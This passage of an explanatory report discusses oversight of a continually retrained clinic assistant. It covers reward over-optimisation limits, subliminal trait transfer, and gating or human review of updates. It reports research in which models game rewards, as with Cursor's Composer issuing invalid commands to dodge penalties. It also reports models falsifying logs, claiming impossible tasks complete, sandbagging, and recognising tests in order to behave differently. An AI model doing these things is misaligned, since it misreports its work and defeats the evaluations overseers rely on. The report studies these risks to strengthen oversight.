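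Some methods learn directly from people's choices without training a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found over-optimisation in these methods too, with GPT-4 judging the replies. Correcting for reply length didn't fix the problem and may have made it worse.

How far a model may safely move also depends on how much preference data the team has. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the gain in true quality:

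$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $K$ is the KL budget, $M$ the number of comparisons, $p$ the share of possible replies that are relevant to a given message, and $\sigma$ the spread in their true quality. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, a larger budget can't raise this limit, and the model may start to over-optimise. The useful budget therefore grows very slowly with the data. Leaving the constants aside, going from 1,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises the logarithm from 6.9 to 11.5, which increases the useful budget by only two thirds and improves the best possible result by about 29 per cent.

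Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score followed the predicted curve closely, with an $R^2$ between about 0.95 and 0.99, though a plain logarithm fitted about equally well for the smallest proxy. They selected or reweighted replies from an existing model instead of training a new one, and haven't tested the rule with human preferences.

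A budget of several nats per reply is far too loose to protect against rare harms, which could occur even within a budget of 0.02 nats. The clinics would still need to test directly for dangerous advice.

Developers often counter over-optimisation by collecting fresh judgements and retraining the reward model as the policy changes. Gao, Schulman and Hilton calculate that doing this over $k$ rounds of reinforcement learning would raise the final gold score by $\beta d \ln k$, where $\beta$ comes from their formula for reinforcement learning. They assume, without testing, that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round and that the distances add together across rounds. The calculation also depends on people's preferences staying fixed while the estimate of them improves. If preferences do stay fixed at the clinics, forbidding the team to relearn the target would do harm, because the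 assistant would keep optimising an outdated estimate.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A model can also shape its successor's target by writing the successor's training examples. Checking those examples may not reveal what the successor will learn from them. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues told a "teacher" model that it loved a particular animal and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything but numbers and fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes named the teacher's.

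Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, report that subliminal learning was reliable in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models but fragile in the open models they tested. They used LoRA, a method that leaves a model's weights unchanged and trains a small add-on whose size is called its rank. The trait generally transferred most strongly at intermediate ranks, and did not transfer when they trained all the weights.

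The effect also depended on the system prompt. In one experiment with a Qwen model, the teacher favoured wolves. The student mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent of its answers when the system prompt was the same as in training, but in 12.9 per cent when there was no system prompt. Without this training, the figure was 8.9 per cent.

Nief and colleagues conclude that this is an unstable way for traits to pass between models. Their explanation may not cover the results with GPT models, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

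A careful reader could have found the security holes or bad advice in the training data that caused emergent misalignment, but would find nothing wrong with the lists of numbers. If the clinics train a candidate on replies that the current assistant wrote, the quality office should record which model wrote each example. It should also test the candidate with the exact system prompt it will have in use, because a test with a different prompt might miss the trait.

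### Models that recognise the test

When the target is learned in training, the acceptance tests have to catch any errors introduced there. They can do so only if the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Reinforcement learning may make this less likely, because a model can earn more reward by working out what the grader scores highly.

OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported a trend of this kind in 2025. They studied part of the training of o3, a reasoning model, before any safety training. The share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent, although this part of the training included no alignment tasks.

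In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (March 2026), OpenAI looked at a broader habit, which it calls metagaming. This is reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor a task, beyond what the task itself mentions. It increased during newer training runs as well. Longer reasoning didn't explain the increase, since in one test the habit grew while the length stayed about the same. Later training, including safety training, had mixed effects:

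| Test | Metagaming: before → released model | Misaligned actions: before → released model |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log | 54.9 → 2.7% | 95.2 → 0.7% |
| Claiming to have completed an impossible programming task | 62.1 → 58.3% | not given |
| Underperforming on purpose | 23.5 → 54.5% | 1.7 → 10.8% |

Even the improvement in the first row is hard to interpret. The model may have learned to act well for good reasons, or it may have learned not to write down its thoughts about grading. OpenAI can't yet tell which.

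Researchers disagree about how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often a model acted covertly, and others with open reasoning models in which it made little or no difference to the answers. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger models were better at detecting tests.

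A model's written answers are a poor guide to whether it has recognised a test. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) used the internal activity of six open models to tell test prompts from ordinary conversations, and did better than chance on every model. But at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers contained no sign that it had recognised a test, and whether an answer contained such a sign was barely related to the internal signal. Test questions also differ from ordinary conversations in style and subject, which may account for part of the signal. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator who declined to assess one leading model's alignment because the model remarked too often that it was being tested.

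Reasoning can hide a change even if the model hasn't recognised a test. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned a small reasoning model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. With reasoning switched on, a version trained on 75 per cent harmful advice answered the test questions like one trained only on correct advice. The difference became visible when the harmful share reached 90 per cent. With reasoning switched off, the answers got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. Kaplan studied only two small models, but the result gives the clinics a reason to test the assistant at every reasoning setting they might use. Otherwise, somebody could later turn the reasoning down to save money and expose a fault that the tests had missed.

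### A new version every five hours

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, which makes a programming tool, retrains its Composer model. The company collects users' responses to the current version, turns them into rewards and adjusts the weights. It then tests the new version for significant regressions and releases it if the results are good. The whole cycle takes about five hours, less time than a committee would need to meet.

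The company says this improved Composer 1.5. In a comparison with live users, the rate at which the model's edits stayed in people's code rose by 2.28 per cent, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent. The company doesn't give the number of users or a margin of error.

Composer also learned two ways to exploit the reward. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model called a tool with an invalid command, so the model learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the penalty. Later, it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed this through monitoring. It corrected both faults by changing how it calculated the reward, so later versions were trained towards a different target.

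Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when real people are trying to get work done. If the reward captures what users want, they say, a model that earns more of it must be better. Both exploits occurred because that condition didn't hold. The feedback also usually arrives within an hour of an edit, so the reward can't reflect a security hole that somebody discovers months later.

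Tests may not cover everything the company trains for, either. Cursor trained a later model, Composer 2.5, to communicate better and to match its effort to the task. Cursor says these qualities matter to users but that existing benchmarks don't capture them well.

At this pace the clinics would release about 1,750 versions a year. Each would handle roughly 28 urgent messages before being replaced, and would normally miss about one. The rollback rule needs 190 urgent messages, and the clinics would be on their seventh version by then. An error budget would hardly work either. If the committee divided 5 per cent equally among a year's candidates and tested each on 2,000 urgent messages, a candidate exactly as good as the incumbent would pass only about 7 per cent of the time. Cursor has far more data, but any organisation that updates this often has to judge the series of versions as a whole,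 because it can't learn enough about each one.

### Approving changes to the target separately

The committee can require separate approval for the target. The record would contain the hash of the reward model, the judge's instructions and version, and the weights. If the team wanted to change any of these, the quality office would score every approved version by both the old and the new target, and show the committee the cases on which the two targets disagree. In the three-version example, the committee would learn that C is 8.8 points below A by the old weights before deciding whether to adopt the new ones. Such a rule would have required a review of OpenAI's decision to add users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards for GPT-4o.

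When the team replaces a model judge, the quality office has to rescore the incumbent model's stored replies with the new judge. Kaplan argues that a judge's biases cancel out if the same judge rates a model before and after an update, unless the change lies entirely in the judge's blind spots. If the judge also changes between the two ratings, the biases no longer cancel out.

But the committee can't read a reward model any more than it can read the assistant. It can check whether the reward model agrees with nurses about ordinary replies, but that is weak evidence of how it will score the unusual replies that training is likely to produce. Gao, Schulman and Hilton give the example of length. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep favouring length well past the point where longer answers are better.

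The target can also change while every file stays the same. If patients get used to warm replies and start to rate neutral ones lower, their ratings will steer the assistant differently even though the formula is the same. Approval of a learned target therefore needs its own expiry date.

### Minimum scores outside the loop

The committee can also set minimum scores that learning may not change. A minimum of 80 for urgent messages would exclude C and allow A and B, whatever the weights. The learned target could then determine which of the remaining versions is selected. This gives the approval a fixed limit for the behaviours the minimums cover, while feedback can still affect the choice.

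The minimum has to be a level the committee would accept permanently, because training may push the assistant down to it. With the relearned weights, one point of satisfaction is worth as much as four points on urgent messages. A version that scored 80 on urgent messages and 90 on satisfaction would total 88.0 and replace B, even though it handles urgent messages worse.

Frequent updates make a minimum performance requirement less reliable, because they give bad candidates more chances to pass by luck. The team could also overfit to the test set by reusing it, and a model that can detect when it is being tested could pass and then behave differently with patients.

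A change budget measured from a fixed version would cover behaviours that have no minimum score, but it would also restrict the improvements that the feedback was supposed to bring.

### Replies judged by people

Nurses could regularly compare a random sample of the assistant's replies with those of a fixed older version, without knowing which is which. If the learned score keeps rising while the nurses' preference for the new replies stays level or falls, the assistant is probably being over-optimised, and the team should stop training.

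The sample can't cover every version of a system that changes several times a day. Comparing 500 pairs at a minute each takes more than eight hours, so a version that lasts five hours would be replaced before the nurses finished. They could compare one version a week instead, but chance could still move the result by about 4 percentage points in either direction, enough to hide a slow decline for several weeks.

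People's judgement is also only a stand-in for what the clinics want. Gao, Schulman and Hilton recall a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. Their experiment leaves this problem out, because its gold model is correct by definition. A nurse can also prefer a reply that sounds thorough but leaves out the most important instruction. The clinics could follow up with some patients to find out whether they did the right thing after reading the reply. That evidence would be better, but it would arrive weeks later and concern a version no longer in use.

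### Approving the procedure instead of each version

If versions change too quickly to review, the committee can instead approve the process that produces them. The FDA already does this for a few listed changes through its change control plans. *SoftModel* (Xie, 2026) proposes a more general design for very small models that keep learning for as long as they are in use, usually taught and operated by a large language model.

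Each model has a committed version that answers real requests and a working copy that may learn and even add new parts to its network. The working copy replaces the committed version only if it scores strictly higher on recent labelled examples that the system never uses for training. The system logs each decision and keeps earlier versions. Xie tested this check with working copies that offered no improvement, and it accepted none of them in ten runs on a series of image-recognition tasks.

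Xie's guarantee is that no accepted change scored below the version it replaced on the evidence available at the time. The sequence from A to B to C could satisfy this guarantee if the recent examples had come to depend more on satisfaction and less on urgent messages. Xie acknowledges this limit and explains why he doesn't keep the old examples in the test. After the world has changed, an outdated model and its replacement can tie on a mixture of old and new examples, and the gate would then block the new one indefinitely. He faces the same dilemma in choosing test data, and he judges updates on the recent data.

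The design has other gaps. The operator who teaches the model also supplies the test examples. Xie says the protection holds against an operator who is careless but honest, and recommends a separate source of test data if that assumption is unsafe. The operator can also restore an older version without passing the gate, although the system logs it. The gate requires only a higher score, so chance could determine the choice between two similar versions. Xie is one independent researcher, and his models are only kilobytes in size, so nobody yet knows how well the design would work for a large language model.

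The clinics could approve such a procedure for three months at a time. The quality office would supply the test messages, and a fixed set of urgent messages would stay in the test even as the recent messages changed. Relearned weights would count as a proposal until the committee had seen how the earlier versions rank under them.

Before signing, the committee could ask the team to run the whole procedure on last year's messages and ratings, and examine the final version. A few days of computing might reveal a drift from urgent messages towards satisfaction. But last year's patients were rating replies from last year's assistant, so their ratings can't show how people would have responded to the versions the procedure created along the way, or how those responses would have changed the target again.
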